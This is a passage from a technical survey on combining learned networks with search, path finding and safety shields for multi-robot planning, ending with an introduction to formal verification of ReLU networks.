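Araneda and colleagues trained a small network for the 15-puzzle on about 1.5 million examples from optimal solutions. It chose the right move in 87.5% of test cases. On 100 standard puzzles with w = 2, ranking by discrepancies needed about a tenth as many state expansions as weighted A* and about a third as much time. The time savings were smaller because running the network slows each expansion. In a second comparison, which the paper also labels w = 2 but appears to be for w = 1.5, counting discrepancies was the only ranking that still beat weighted A* on time. The researchers also tested artificial policies of known accuracy on smaller puzzles and concluded that a policy is worth using once it is about 80% accurate. The advantage disappears as w approaches 1, because both methods must then expand nearly the same states to prove the bound.

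A focal search can also stall, because no goal is eligible until f_min reaches C*/w. With w = 1.2 and an optimum of 130, f_min must rise from 100 to more than 108, and a network that keeps choosing states with f above f_min can delay this for a long time. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (Vu, Le and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by following the guide at each step with a probability of, say, 70%, and otherwise exploring a state with f_min. Such a state is always on the focal list, so the cost bound still holds.

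The experiments covered seven values of w, from 1.05 to 2, with limits of 300 seconds and, for the sliding-tile puzzles, five million generated states. The new method raised the success rate on those puzzles from 44.3% to 83.6%. For pancake sorting, the rate rose only from 70.2% to 72.0%, and the new method explored about 35% more states on the instances that both methods solved. In the pancake instance examined closely, the goal was eligible as soon as the search generated it, so raising f_min was wasted effort. The guides in these experiments were hand-written, but the remedy and its proof also apply when the guide is a network.

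### Learned choices in conflict-based search

Conflict-based search, a multi-agent path finding (MAPF) method, keeps a tree of tentative plans. The root contains a cheapest path for each robot. At each step, the search takes the leaf with the lowest total cost and returns its paths if no robots collide. Otherwise, it picks one collision between two robots and creates two child nodes. Each child bars a different one of the two robots from the place and time of the collision and replans only that robot's path.

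Conflict-based search returns an optimal plan when a solution exists, even if a network chooses which conflict to split first. No split loses a conflict-free plan, and a node's cost is a lower bound on the cost of every plan that obeys its constraints, because each robot takes its lowest-cost permitted path and ignores the others. Both facts hold for any choice of conflict. If no solution exists, the search can run forever whichever conflicts the network chooses, so it does not meet LaValle's stricter definition of completeness.

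In *Learning to Resolve Conflicts for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Conflict-Based Search*, Huang, Dilkina and Koenig trained a fast linear ranking function to imitate an oracle, a slow procedure that picks conflicts to keep the tree small. This produced smaller trees, shorter running times and higher success rates than the best solver of the time. *AOC-CBS* (2026), which extends the method to continuous time, compares five selection rules with everything else fixed. The most thorough rule tries every conflict, running two path searches for each, and selects the one whose lower-cost child raises the cost most. Trying only 8 or 16 conflicts was enough to find a good one. A learned ranking could avoid these trial searches altogether.

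A network can safely choose which node to explore next only if its choices are restricted. If it could pick any leaf and the search returned the first conflict-free plan, the plan's cost would have no bound. *Accelerating Multi-Agent Planning Using Graph Transformers with Bounded Suboptimality* (2023) therefore lets a network rank only the nodes on a focal list, whose costs are within a factor w of the lower bound. This preserves both completeness and the cost bound.

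Some solvers also use focal search to plan each robot's path. The paths in a node may then cost more than necessary, so the node's cost is no longer a lower bound. *Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (2025) explains that a focal search can return both the path's cost and the search's final f_min, which is a proven lower bound. The tree search can add up these lower bounds for all robots in each node and allow nodes that cost up to w times the smallest sum in the tree. If it used w times the smallest node cost instead, the factor would apply twice, and w = 1.2 would only guarantee a solution within 1.44 times the optimal cost.

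### Pruning, beams and neighbourhood search

The guarantees so far rely on the search keeping each state or branch until it has dealt with it. Suppose the optimal plan costs 105, and the only state that leads to it has f = 100. The search deletes this state because a network classifies it as hopeless. If the next-lowest f is 130, a focal search with w = 1.2 now accepts any goal that costs up to 156. It still reports that the plan is within 20% of the optimum, although the plan can cost up to 49% more than the optimum. If no other path leads to the goal, the search reports that no solution exists.

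The search can avoid both errors by setting rejected states aside instead of deleting them. It must still count them when it calculates f_min and return to them when nothing else is eligible. A wrong rejection then only makes the search slower.

Beam search keeps only the few highest-ranked states at each level, so a low rank can remove the only solution. Araneda and colleagues note that earlier combinations of beam search with such rankings gave no cost bound. They also tested a complete search with no cost bound, which explores the policy's preferred successors first and keeps the others on a second list. It was the fastest method they tried on the 8-puzzle and pancake sorting, but on the 15-puzzle it solved very few instances within 1.5 times the optimum.

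Large neighbourhood search starts with a path for every robot, possibly with collisions. It repeatedly picks a group of robots and replans them while the others keep their paths. A network can choose the group or replan its paths. The method is incomplete even without a network, because resolving a jam may require replanning more robots at once than any group it tries contains. *Goal-Branching LaCAM* (Chang and Harabor, 2026) classes MAPF-LNS2, a leading solver of this type, and its extensions as incomplete. Neighbourhood search can still safely improve a collision-free plan. If it accepts only lower-cost, collision-free replacements, the plan stays valid and any bound on its cost still holds.

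### Learned move orders in LaCAM

LaCAM, a MAPF planner that Okumura introduced in 2023, searches over configurations, each giving the positions of all robots at one time. Every robot can wait or move in up to four directions, so ten robots can have almost 10 million joint moves. LaCAM avoids listing them all by generating one successor at a time.

A fast routine called PIBT produces the first successor. Each robot ranks its own cell and the neighbouring ones, normally by distance to its target, and the robots choose in order of priority. If a robot chooses a cell whose occupant has not yet chosen, the occupant must choose before the move is settled. If the occupant has nowhere to go, the robot that chose its cell tries the next one in its ranking. Any joint move that PIBT returns has no vertex or swapping conflicts, whatever the rankings.

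Each time LaCAM returns to a configuration, it adds constraints. It might first fix robot 1's move, then the moves of robots 1 and 2, and so on until it has fixed every robot's move. The constraints at the last level cover every possible joint move, so LaCAM drops a configuration only after generating all its valid successors, and the rankings affect only their order. *Solving Multi-Agent Sokoban via LaCAM* (2026) describes this as postponing the exponential branching while keeping the search exhaustive. *Symbolic Planning and Multi-Agent Path Finding in Extremely Dense Environments* (2025) uses the same argument to prove that a planner for rearranging blocks is complete, even though it replaces PIBT with another routine.

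In *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2025) present LaGAT, a planner that sorts each robot's possible moves by the probabilities a network assigns them. They trained the network on plans for 21,000 small problems from lacam3, a leading conventional version of LaCAM, and then on 1,000 more for the map where they would use it. The network has to be small to run fast enough, so it makes mistakes, and robots often move back and forth between two cells.

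LaGAT therefore compares each new configuration with a few earlier ones. If a robot that has not reached its target is in the same cell as before, with the same neighbours, LaGAT returns to the earlier configuration and ranks that robot's moves by distance instead. It also discards the constraints it has already tried there. The enumeration can still finish, because each of these resets permanently removes at least one more robot from the network's guidance at that configuration. With n robots, there can be at most n resets per configuration. Jain and colleagues also prove that LaGAT is complete.

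On three crowded maps, LaGAT took longer than lacam3 to find a first plan, but its plan had a much lower cost. LaGAT's plans still had lower costs after both planners spent the rest of a 30-second limit improving their plans. On larger, more open maps, LaGAT's first plans were slightly worse than those of lacam3. Jain and colleagues recommend LaGAT for small maps, around 20 by 20 cells, with many obstacles and robots. LaCAM does not bound the cost of its first plan, with or without a network. An extended version, LaCAM*, converges to an optimal plan if it has enough time.

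Chang and Harabor proved more generally that LaCAM stays complete when a rule adds extra successors ahead of the planner's own, as long as the rule adds only finitely many per configuration and each is a valid joint move. Their rule deals with jams by giving a blocking robot a temporary goal elsewhere, and they suggest that a network could learn where to send it. In their experiments, the planner solved about as many instances with random temporary goals as with goals chosen by analysing the corridors, but the chosen goals reduced plan cost by 11%. A network would probably have more scope to reduce plan cost than to solve more instances.

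### Mixing learned and uniform samples

Planners that connect random configurations are at best probabilistically complete, and they can lose even this guarantee if a learned sampler never draws from a narrow gap. A simple fix is to draw a fixed share ℓ of the samples uniformly and the rest from the network.

Suppose the planner needs one sample in a gap that takes up 0.1% of the space. If ℓ is 0.1, each draw falls in the gap with a probability of at least 0.0001, even if the network avoids the gap entirely. After 50,000 draws, the chance of having missed it is below 0.7%. Uniform sampling alone would reach that level after about 5,000 draws, so the planner needs ten times as many samples with the worst possible network. This slowdown occurs only if the network is bad. In one comparison in *Learning Sampling Distributions for Robot Motion Planning* (2017), a learned sampler was about as good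 as the alternatives at finding a plan, but it came within 5% of the best cost almost immediately.

An argument in *Fast Marching Tree* (2013) extends this reasoning to cost. A planner is asymptotically optimal if, with probability one, the cost of its plan converges to the optimum as the number of samples grows. The usual proof applies to the uniform samples alone, but because they are sparser than the full set, the planner must use a larger connection radius. If a fraction ℓ of the samples is uniform, the radius grows by a factor of (1/ℓ)^(1/d) in d dimensions. With ℓ = 0.1, this is about 3.2 in the plane and 1.4 for an arm with seven joints. Adding the network's samples back can then lower but not raise the cost of paths that stay at least one connection radius away from obstacles.

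This last step assumes that adding the extra samples doesn't change the radius. It doesn't directly cover planners that connect each sample to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, because a dense cluster of learned samples could take up all those connections.

A network can also reject uniform samples instead of adding its own, as in *Learning Implicit Sampling Distributions for Motion Planning* (2018). If it rejects every sample in the gap, the planner again has none there. Accepting every sample with at least some fixed positive probability, regardless of the network's output, solves this problem too.

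None of these results bounds the cost of the plan that a planner has found by a deadline. *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (2011) shows that, outside trivial cases, no sampling-based planner reaches the optimum in a finite number of iterations.

### Finding a plan before time runs out

A complete planner can still often fail when it has a deadline. Chang and Harabor tested LaCAM* on maze and room maps of 32 by 32 cells, with robots on 60% to 90% of the free cells. Within 30 seconds, it solved 44% of the runs, but none of those in which robots filled more than 80% of the free cells. With temporary goals, the planner solved 89% with the same guarantee, but plan cost rose by an average of 22% in the runs that both versions solved.

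One of their examples has only three robots, in a seven-cell corridor with two side pockets. One robot must move four cells away from its target to let the others pass. PIBT never proposes this move, so LaCAM* found the solution only by working through its constraints, which took at least 1,477 steps. With temporary goals, the median was 66.5 steps.

Incompleteness is also a poor guide to practical performance. Chang and Harabor count methods based on large neighbourhood search among the strongest on crowded maps, although these methods don't guarantee completeness. But when Jain and colleagues ran one of them on a crowded warehouse map with 128 robots, it solved no instances in 30 seconds. Reports of success rates therefore need to state the time limit, the map and the number of robots.

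A designer can limit the time lost to a bad network by running the guided search alongside a conventional one, giving each half of the processor's time, and stopping as soon as either finds a plan. The combination takes at most about twice as long as the conventional search alone. If both searches guarantee a plan whose cost is within w times the optimum, so does the combination. But if the conventional search would take an hour, a robot with a 30-second deadline may still have no plan in time, so it needs a safe way to wait or stop.

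## Checking the network's choices at run time

When a policy controls a robot directly, there is no search to correct a bad choice. A shield can still keep the robot safe by replacing unsafe actions before the robot carries them out.

### The condition a shield needs

A shield uses a set P of permitted states, none of which is a collision. An action is safe in a state of P if every state it can lead to is also in P. If the network's action is safe, the shield lets it through, and otherwise it substitutes a safe one. This requires every state in P to have at least one safe action. A robot that starts in P then stays in P indefinitely, whatever the network proposes.

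The hard part is choosing P. The wheeled robot that faced a wall earlier could stop instantly, so P could contain every position in front of the wall. Suppose instead that the robot travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If it is moving at this speed 1 metre from the wall, every available action leads to a collision, so P must exclude this state. A shield that checked only whether the next step hits the wall would let the robot enter this state, where no safe action remains.

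In multi-agent path finding (MAPF), the condition is easy to meet. P contains every arrangement in which the robots occupy different cells, and all of them can always wait safely, because waiting robots neither enter each other's cells nor swap places.

### From stopping robots to moving them aside

*Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple collision shield called CS-Naive. It finds the robots whose chosen actions would make them collide and makes those robots wait. A robot that now waits may block another, so the shield repeats the check until no conflicts remain. Each round stops at least one more robot, so there are at most as many rounds as robots. However, waiting robots tend to stay waiting. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (2026) warns that repairs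 which only add waits can leave too many robots waiting indefinitely.

CS-Naive also ignores most of the network's output. A robot that cannot have its first choice may have a perfectly good second one. Veerapaneni and colleagues therefore pass all the network's action probabilities to PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking), the routine that LaCAM uses to generate moves. PIBT plans a single time step as follows:

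1. Give each robot a different priority and go through the robots from highest to lowest, skipping any that already have a move.
2. Go through the robot's options (four directions and waiting) in order of preference. Skip obstacles, cells that another robot has reserved, and moves that would swap two robots.
3. Reserve the first remaining option. If no undecided robot stands there, the move is final.
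4. If an undecided robot does stand there, it inherits the first robot's priority and must choose next, by the same rules.
5. If the second robot finds a move, both moves are final. If it does not, it stays where it is, and the first robot tries its next option.

In the last step, backtracking, the routine in *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2023) returns "valid" or "invalid" to the robot that requested the cell. A chain of such requests can involve many robots.

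CS-PIBT, the shield that Veerapaneni and colleagues built from this routine, ranks a robot's options by the network's probabilities, where ordinary PIBT uses distance. It can sort the options from most to least probable, or draw them at random without replacement, so that an option with a probability of 0.6 comes first 60% of the time. The random draws gave much better results. As in LaCAM, the moves never conflict, whatever the ranking.

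### Two robots in a corridor

In this example, a corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, with a pocket beside cell 3. A red robot must go from cell 1 to cell 5, and a blue robot must go from cell 5 to cell 1. They can pass each other if one steps into the pocket. The network always ranks the next cell towards the target first, waiting second and everything else after that, and the red robot has the higher priority. The table gives the red robot's cell first and the blue robot's second. In the last column, a loop replaces the pocket, with seven more cells, numbered 6 to 12, leading from cell 5 back to cell 1.

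| Time | CS-Naive | CS-PIBT | CS-PIBT on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| 1 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | 2, 4 | 4, 5 | 5, 6 |

With CS-Naive, the network proposes moving both robots into cell 3 at time 1, so the shield stops both. Their inputs have not changed, so the network proposes the same moves again and the shield rejects them again. The robots never collide, but they wait forever in a deadlock.

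CS-PIBT gets a little further. It lets the red robot into cell 3, and the red robot then pushes the blue one back to cell 5, the end of the corridor. The blue robot has nowhere to go from there, and the red robot's second choice is to wait, so both again wait forever. Using the pocket would have solved the problem, but the network never ranks it above waiting, and PIBT plans only one step ahead.

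### PIBT's progress theorem

According to a theorem in *winPIBT* (2019), ordinary PIBT brings every robot to its target within diam(G) · |A| time steps if the graph is "dodgeable". Here |A| is the number of robots and diam(G) is the largest shortest-path distance between any two cells. Biconnected graphs, which stay connected when any one cell is removed, are dodgeable. The corridor is not biconnected, because removing cell 2 cuts off cell 1.

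*Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) outlines why the theorem holds. The argument has three steps:

- The robot with the highest priority can enter any neighbouring cell. In a biconnected graph, its own cell and the one it wants lie on a common loop of at least three cells, so the robots on that loop can make room by all moving along one cell.
- This robot always chooses the next cell on a shortest path, so it arrives within diam(G) steps.
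- A robot's priority rises at every time step until it arrives, and then drops. Every robot therefore gets the highest priority sooner or later.

The loop in the last column of the table is biconnected. It has 12 cells and a diameter of 6, so each of the two robots should arrive within 12 steps. The network's ranking agrees with ranking by distance here, so the theorem applies. The red robot arrives at time 4 and its priority drops. The blue robot then pushes it back along the corridor and arrives in cell 1 at time 9, with the red robot in cell 12. The red robot now has priority, so it pushes the blue robot back and returns to cell 5 at time 14, with the blue robot in cell 6, as at time 4. These ten steps then repeat forever.

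The theorem holds here because each robot arrived in time, but the two are never on their targets at once. A plan exists that would put them both there, with the blue robot taking the long way round. Endless motion of this kind is called a livelock. It does little harm in a warehouse that gives each robot a new task on arrival, but it means PIBT is not a complete planner for the standard MAPF problem. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) reports local deadlocks and livelocks in a version of PIBT for robots with restricted turning. One added technique removed most of the local deadlocks, but some livelocks remained.

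When a network supplies the preferences, the first step of the argument still holds, because PIBT tries every option if necessary, whatever the order. The second step fails. If the network ranks waiting first for every robot, PIBT accepts this as a valid set of moves, and all the robots stay in place on any graph. A less extreme fault also breaks the argument, since the robot with the highest priority can move back and forth between two cells, as the robots of Jain and colleagues often did.

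The third step holds only if priorities carry over from one time step to the next. Restarting PIBT at every time step loses them, so the same robot can be blocked again and again (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2026, *PRIMAL3*).

Only the robot with the highest priority has to follow a shortest path, so one repair is for the shield to rank that robot's options by distance and leave the other robots' options to the network. If priorities also persist and the graph is biconnected, the original time limit applies again. If options are instead drawn at random, each with at least some fixed positive probability, the top robot eventually reaches its target with probability one, but the wait may be too long to be useful. Neither remedy ensures that all the robots are at their targets at the same time. That requires running CS-PIBT inside a search such as LaCAM, which can return to an earlier arrangement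 of the robots and try different moves.

### Two learned planners for large fleets

A shield has less to correct if the robots coordinate before they act. Where either robot could go first in the corridor, a well-trained policy gives "go" and "wait" a probability of one half each. If the robots then draw their actions independently, both go in a quarter of cases and both wait in another quarter. Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues proved in *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) that neither better training nor a larger network can remove this error, because independent draws cannot reproduce the expert's joint behaviour when the right choice for one robot depends on what another has chosen.

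The DMM planner has robots make random provisional choices as part of their communication. Each robot starts with random preferences over the five actions and sends them to as many as 12 neighbours. The network then gives the robot new action probabilities that take the neighbours' preferences into account. The robot draws a provisional action from these and shifts its own preferences a quarter of the way towards it. After four rounds, it takes the action it prefers. In a corridor test, 94.8% of DMM's joint choices were valid, compared with about 50% for three earlier policies. With 12 rounds, the figure rose to 99.9%.

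DMM does not prevent the remaining invalid choices, so Vyaltsev and colleagues ran it with CS-PIBT on 1,600 benchmark tasks with 32 to 8,000 robots. The combination solved 1,598 tasks, while the best conventional search solved 1,569. Their limits were not equivalent, because the conventional searches had 600 seconds per task and DMM had 5,000 moves. The benchmark also left out one map on which no method had solved a task in preliminary runs.

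In mazes with between 131,072 and 1,048,576 robots, DMM brought every robot to its target in all 16 runs. Ordinary PIBT, which ranks moves by distance, completed none of them. In the runs with the most robots, PIBT had an average of 89% of them on target when time ran out. It did worse even though it has a progress theorem and DMM does not. The theorem would have helped little here even on a suitable graph, because it does not guarantee that all robots will be on their targets at the same time.

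For the benchmark, Vyaltsev and colleagues also added code that records every arrangement the robots have been in. If CS-PIBT returns an old one, the code bars one robot's move and runs CS-PIBT again. An earlier policy, HMAGAT, solved 1,576 tasks with this addition and 1,556 without it, but DMM did not improve. The code never backtracks to an earlier arrangement, so it does not make the planner complete. Repeats are harder to detect when robots move continuously. For example, *db-LaCAM* (2025) notes that a robot that returns to the same position facing another way is in a new state. Its planner instead checks for robots whose estimated distance to the goal alternately rises and falls.

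PRIMAL3, a planner by He and colleagues, changes the shield's priorities. A counter records how many steps have passed since the robot was last on its target. The shield adds a priority that the network learns and a term for the remaining distance. In mazes of 32 by 32 cells with 64 robots, these changes raised the success rate from 88.0% to 93.5%. With 128 robots, PRIMAL3 solved only about half of the mazes, although nearly all the robots reached their targets. On more open maps, it solved 95% of instances with 10,000 robots and completed single runs with 50,000 and 100,000.

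The counter can repair the third step of PIBT's argument if the learned term stays within fixed limits and cannot outweigh a long wait. The second step is still missing, because the network still ranks the moves of every robot, including the one with the highest priority. The method therefore guarantees only what CS-PIBT does, that no robots will collide in the next step. The results that He and colleagues report about progress are measurements, not proofs.

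### Robots that move continuously

PIBT needs a graph and moves of equal length. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) keeps a learned policy that steers disc-shaped robots through open space, and calls a conventional planner only when the robots get stuck. The code checks for three signs: slow robots next to other slow robots that are making no headway, a robot that has taken too long to reach its next waypoint, and a pair about to collide. It then lays a small grid over the robots involved and runs the Push and Rotate solver to work out how they can get past each other. The learned policy follows the resulting waypoints.

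Wang and colleagues prove that this clears the deadlock in finite time if the local problem has a solution and every connected part of the grid has at least two empty cells. But the proof assumes that the learned policy reaches each waypoint. They justify this by the bound on the robot's speed, which limits how early the robot can arrive but not how late. The proof also does not rule out collisions between waypoints, because the policy itself handles avoidance there.

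The claim "deadlock-free" therefore rests partly on experiments, although their results are strong. With four to eight robots in a doorway or a corridor, the policy alone succeeded in 0% to 48% of runs and the hybrid in 95% to 100%. These figures need some caution because the paper reports 100 runs for each setting, but several of its percentages, such as 98.44%, cannot come from 100 runs.

*CoRL-MPPI* (Dergachev, Pshenitsyn and colleagues, 2025) applies safety constraints before the robot chooses a control. Every tenth of a second, each robot draws 1,500 random control sequences for the next three seconds, half around a learned policy's suggestions and half around the previous solution. Before drawing them, the controller shifts and narrows the distributions so that the first three controls meet the safety constraints with a prescribed probability. It then scores each sequence, forms a weighted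 average and carries out its first step. The constraints come from ORCA, a standard method in which two robots on a collision course each make part of the change in velocity needed to avoid colliding.

According to Dergachev and colleagues, adding the policy preserves the safety guarantees of the earlier controller, MPPI-ORCA, but they give no theorem or proof. A proof would have to account for the averaging of sampled controls. Because the constraints are linear, the average satisfies them if every sampled control does, but a few of the 1,500 samples may not. The proof would also have to cover a whole run, because risk accumulates over the steps. If the risk at each step were 0.1% and the steps were independent, the risk over 1,000 steps would be about 63%.

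This gap mattered in the experiments. In one scene, despite its guarantee, MPPI-ORCA collided in 5% of runs with robots that can turn on the spot and in 40% with car-like robots. The new controller had no collisions when controlling robots that can turn on the spot. With car-like robots, it collided in 3% of runs in one of the three scenes. The learned policy alone, tested on robots that can turn on the spot, collided in 28% to 92% of runs, so most of the safety comes from the conventional part. The policy makes the search more efficient. In one scene, cutting the number of samples from 1,500 to 250 increased delays by 5% with the policy and 28% without it.

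### Checking a trajectory and keeping a way to stop

When a network proposes a whole trajectory, code can check it for collisions before the robot follows it. If the check fails, a moving robot needs another trajectory, so planners commonly keep a fallback that the code has already checked, usually braking to a halt. In each planning cycle, the code checks the part of the new trajectory that the robot would follow before the next cycle, followed by a full stop. If both are free of collisions, the robot adopts the new trajectory. Otherwise, it carries out the stop approved in the previous check.

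Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second, needs 2 metres to stop, and replans every half second. A wall is 3.4 metres ahead, and the network keeps proposing to drive straight on. Each check adds the 1 metre the robot would drive before replanning to the 2 metres it needs to stop. The total is 3 metres, so the first proposal passes. Half a second later, the wall is only 2.4 metres away, so the check fails and the robot brakes, stopping 0.4 metres from the wall. If the code had checked only the next half second of driving, it would have approved the second proposal too, and the robot would then have been 1.4 metres from the wall, unable to stop in time.

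This argument works for any network, but only if the robot is safe once it has stopped. That is a reasonable assumption in front of a wall, but not on a railway crossing, and an aeroplane cannot stop in flight. If other things move, the check also needs limits on where they could be by the time the robot stops. For some systems, a barrier function can describe the permitted states directly, and a filter built on it makes the smallest change to the network's command that keeps the system within them.

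Braking keeps the robot safe but leaves the task unfinished. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, store complete alternative plans instead. Their planners include diffusion models and vision-language models with millions of parameters, while the verifiers they could use handle only a few hundred neurons. The planners also propose motions that the robot can't perform exactly. The method therefore leaves the planner unverified, holds one proposed trajectory fixed, and verifies a small network of at most 100 neurons that steers the robot along it.

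For each trajectory, the verifier computes an over-approximate set of the states the robot could be in at each time step, given any starting state in a small box and any disturbance up to a known size. If every set lies in the safe region and the last one lies in the goal region, the trajectory goes into a library. At run time, the system picks trajectories from the library to imitate the original planner wherever that is safe. Nath and colleagues applied this method to a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables and a physical wheeled robot, among other systems.

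The result is a worst-case guarantee that holds for any planner, provided that the equations of motion, the disturbance limit and the safe region are correct and the robot starts inside the box for which the trajectory was certified. If somebody moves a pallet into the safe region, the verifier must check stored trajectories again, because they may no longer be valid. The proof covers the robot only until the last time step. The robot then needs either a safe way to remain at the goal or another certified trajectory that starts there.

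### Margins, delays and bad sensor readings

A shield has to allow for errors in the robot's measurements, and these allowances make it conservative. Suppose the wall in the braking example could be half a metre closer than the sensor indicates. The first check then needs 3.5 metres instead of 3, so the robot brakes at once and stops 1.4 metres from the measured position of the wall instead of 0.4. In a narrow doorway, the same margin on both sides could leave no room to pass. Computing time has a similar effect. If the check takes a tenth of a second, it must also allow for the 0.2 metres the robot covers in that time.

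In large fleets, the shield can become slow. With 131,072 robots, CS-PIBT took about 1.2 milliseconds of each DMM step. With eight times as many robots, it took more than 200 times as long, 249 of the step's 763 milliseconds. Vyaltsev and colleagues process separate groups of conflicting robots in parallel, but in a dense crowd the groups merge, and PIBT must process their robots one at a time.

Crowding also affects whether the system still counts as decentralised. *Work Smarter Not Harder* (2024) says that CS-PIBT keeps the system decentralised because only robots in conflict need to communicate. Vyaltsev and colleagues call their shielded system centralised because its shield uses the positions of all the robots. These are different implementations, but even a local shield needs long chains of messages when nearly every robot is in conflict.

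The guarantee also depends on facts that PIBT cannot check. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) assumes that each robot has a map, knows its own position, and can communicate with others up to two cells away, and that all robots move at the same time. In the corridor, the red robot enters cell 4 just as the blue one leaves it. If the blue robot's wheels slip, the red robot may run into it, even though PIBT's moves were valid. A robot whose position estimate is off by one cell may reserve the wrong cell.

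Finally, a shield can make the network perform worse. Overriding an action may put the robot in a situation that was rare in the network's training. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) found that CS-PIBT often improved learned policies, but that one large policy, MAPF-GPT-85M, did worse with it in mazes with few robots. The shield can also hide how good a policy is. In *Work Smarter Not Harder*, a simple policy with CS-PIBT outperformed policies trained on far more data, so a high success rate may be due more to the shield than to the network. Testing each policy with and without the shield separates the two effects.

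## Proving properties of a network on its own

The most developed methods for verifying a network on its own prove open-loop properties, which forbid certain outputs for every input in a given region.

A network is a long but simple calculation. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant together, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The most common one is ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

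A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how verifiers work:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5. It holds because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to prove this from the weights alone.

### One case split per neuron

Let z₁ and z₂ be the sums that enter the two neurons, and a₁ and a₂ their outputs. Then z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and y = a₁ + a₂. To search for a failure, the verifier adds the constraint y > 1.5. All of this is linear except the step from z to a, which has two linear cases. Each neuron is either active, with z ≥ 0 and a = z, or inactive, with z ≤ 0 and a = 0. Once the verifier fixes a case for every neuron, linear programming can quickly find a solution or show that none exists.

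| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible x | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| Active | Active | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

No case reaches 1.5, so the property holds. If one had, its solution would have included a value of x that breaks the property.

This procedure is both sound and complete, but n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of cases. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10^90.

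Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm for any NP-complete problem that avoids exponential time in the worst case. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. To show that it is as hard as every other problem in NP, they translated a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a whole list of clauses, each of which joins three conditions with "or", such as "p or q or not r". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not r" becomes 1 − r, and the clause becomes

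1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r))).

For each 3-SAT clause, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one of the clause's three conditions holds and 0 if none does. It then adds up the values for all n clauses. The sum equals n only if the inputs satisfy every clause, so a verifier that can tell whether n is a possible output can also solve 3-SAT.

The published proof needs a small repair, but the theorem still holds. A network's inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so extra neurons must exclude the values in between. The paper uses ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), with a very small ε, and states that this lies between 0 and ε only if x is close to 0 or 1. However, it is also 0 at x = 0.5. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) works instead because, for inputs from 0 to 1, it is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

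The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas. According to Ladner and colleagues, four tools solved all of them in 2026. Another tool, NNV, found a counterexample in all 50 networks that had one, but proved none of the other 50 safe. To prove a network safe, a tool has to rule out every possible assignment, whereas it can find a counterexample by guessing a single assignment correctly.

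### Exact solvers

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a solver for one branch of mathematics, in this case linear arithmetic. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the SMT solver can identify which ones caused it and undo several choices at once.

Mixed-integer programming gives each neuron a variable b that must be 0 or 1, and replaces a = ReLU(z) with four inequalities:

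a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ M · b, a ≤ z + M · (1 − b).

M is a constant at least as large as the largest absolute value z can take. If b is 1, the inequalities force a = z, and if b is 0, they force a = 0. The solver first lets each b take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If the result is inconclusive, the solver fixes the b variables at 0 or 1, one at a time.

The choice of M strongly affects how much splitting the solver has to do. In the example, y can be as large as M when b is allowed to be fractional. With M = 1, the smallest valid value, the upper bound is 1, which completes the proof without fixing any b. With M = 100, the bound is 100 and the solver has to start splitting. Mixed-integer programming therefore works best when another method has already found tight limits on each neuron's input.

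Katz and colleagues compared existing solvers on eight simple queries about networks with 300 neurons, with a limit of four hours per query. Of the four SMT solvers, two solved two queries each and two solved none. Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. Their encoding for Gurobi used a "very large" M, so the comparison may understate what mixed-integer programming can do.

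Their own solver, Reluplex, answered all eight queries in 2 to 93 seconds. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming that starts with values that break some of the constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex lets values break the ReLU relation temporarily as well, and splits a neuron into cases only if repairs keep failing. The paper illustrates this with the same equations as the example here, and asks whether y can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1:

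1. Start with every variable at 0. Since y is too small, set it to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals a₁ + a₂, so set a₁ to 0.5.
3. Now a₁ no longer equals ReLU(z₁), so set z₁ to 0.5.
4. Since z₁ must equal x, set x to 0.5. This makes z₂ equal to −0.5, for which a₂ = 0 is already correct.

Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 answers the query without a single split.

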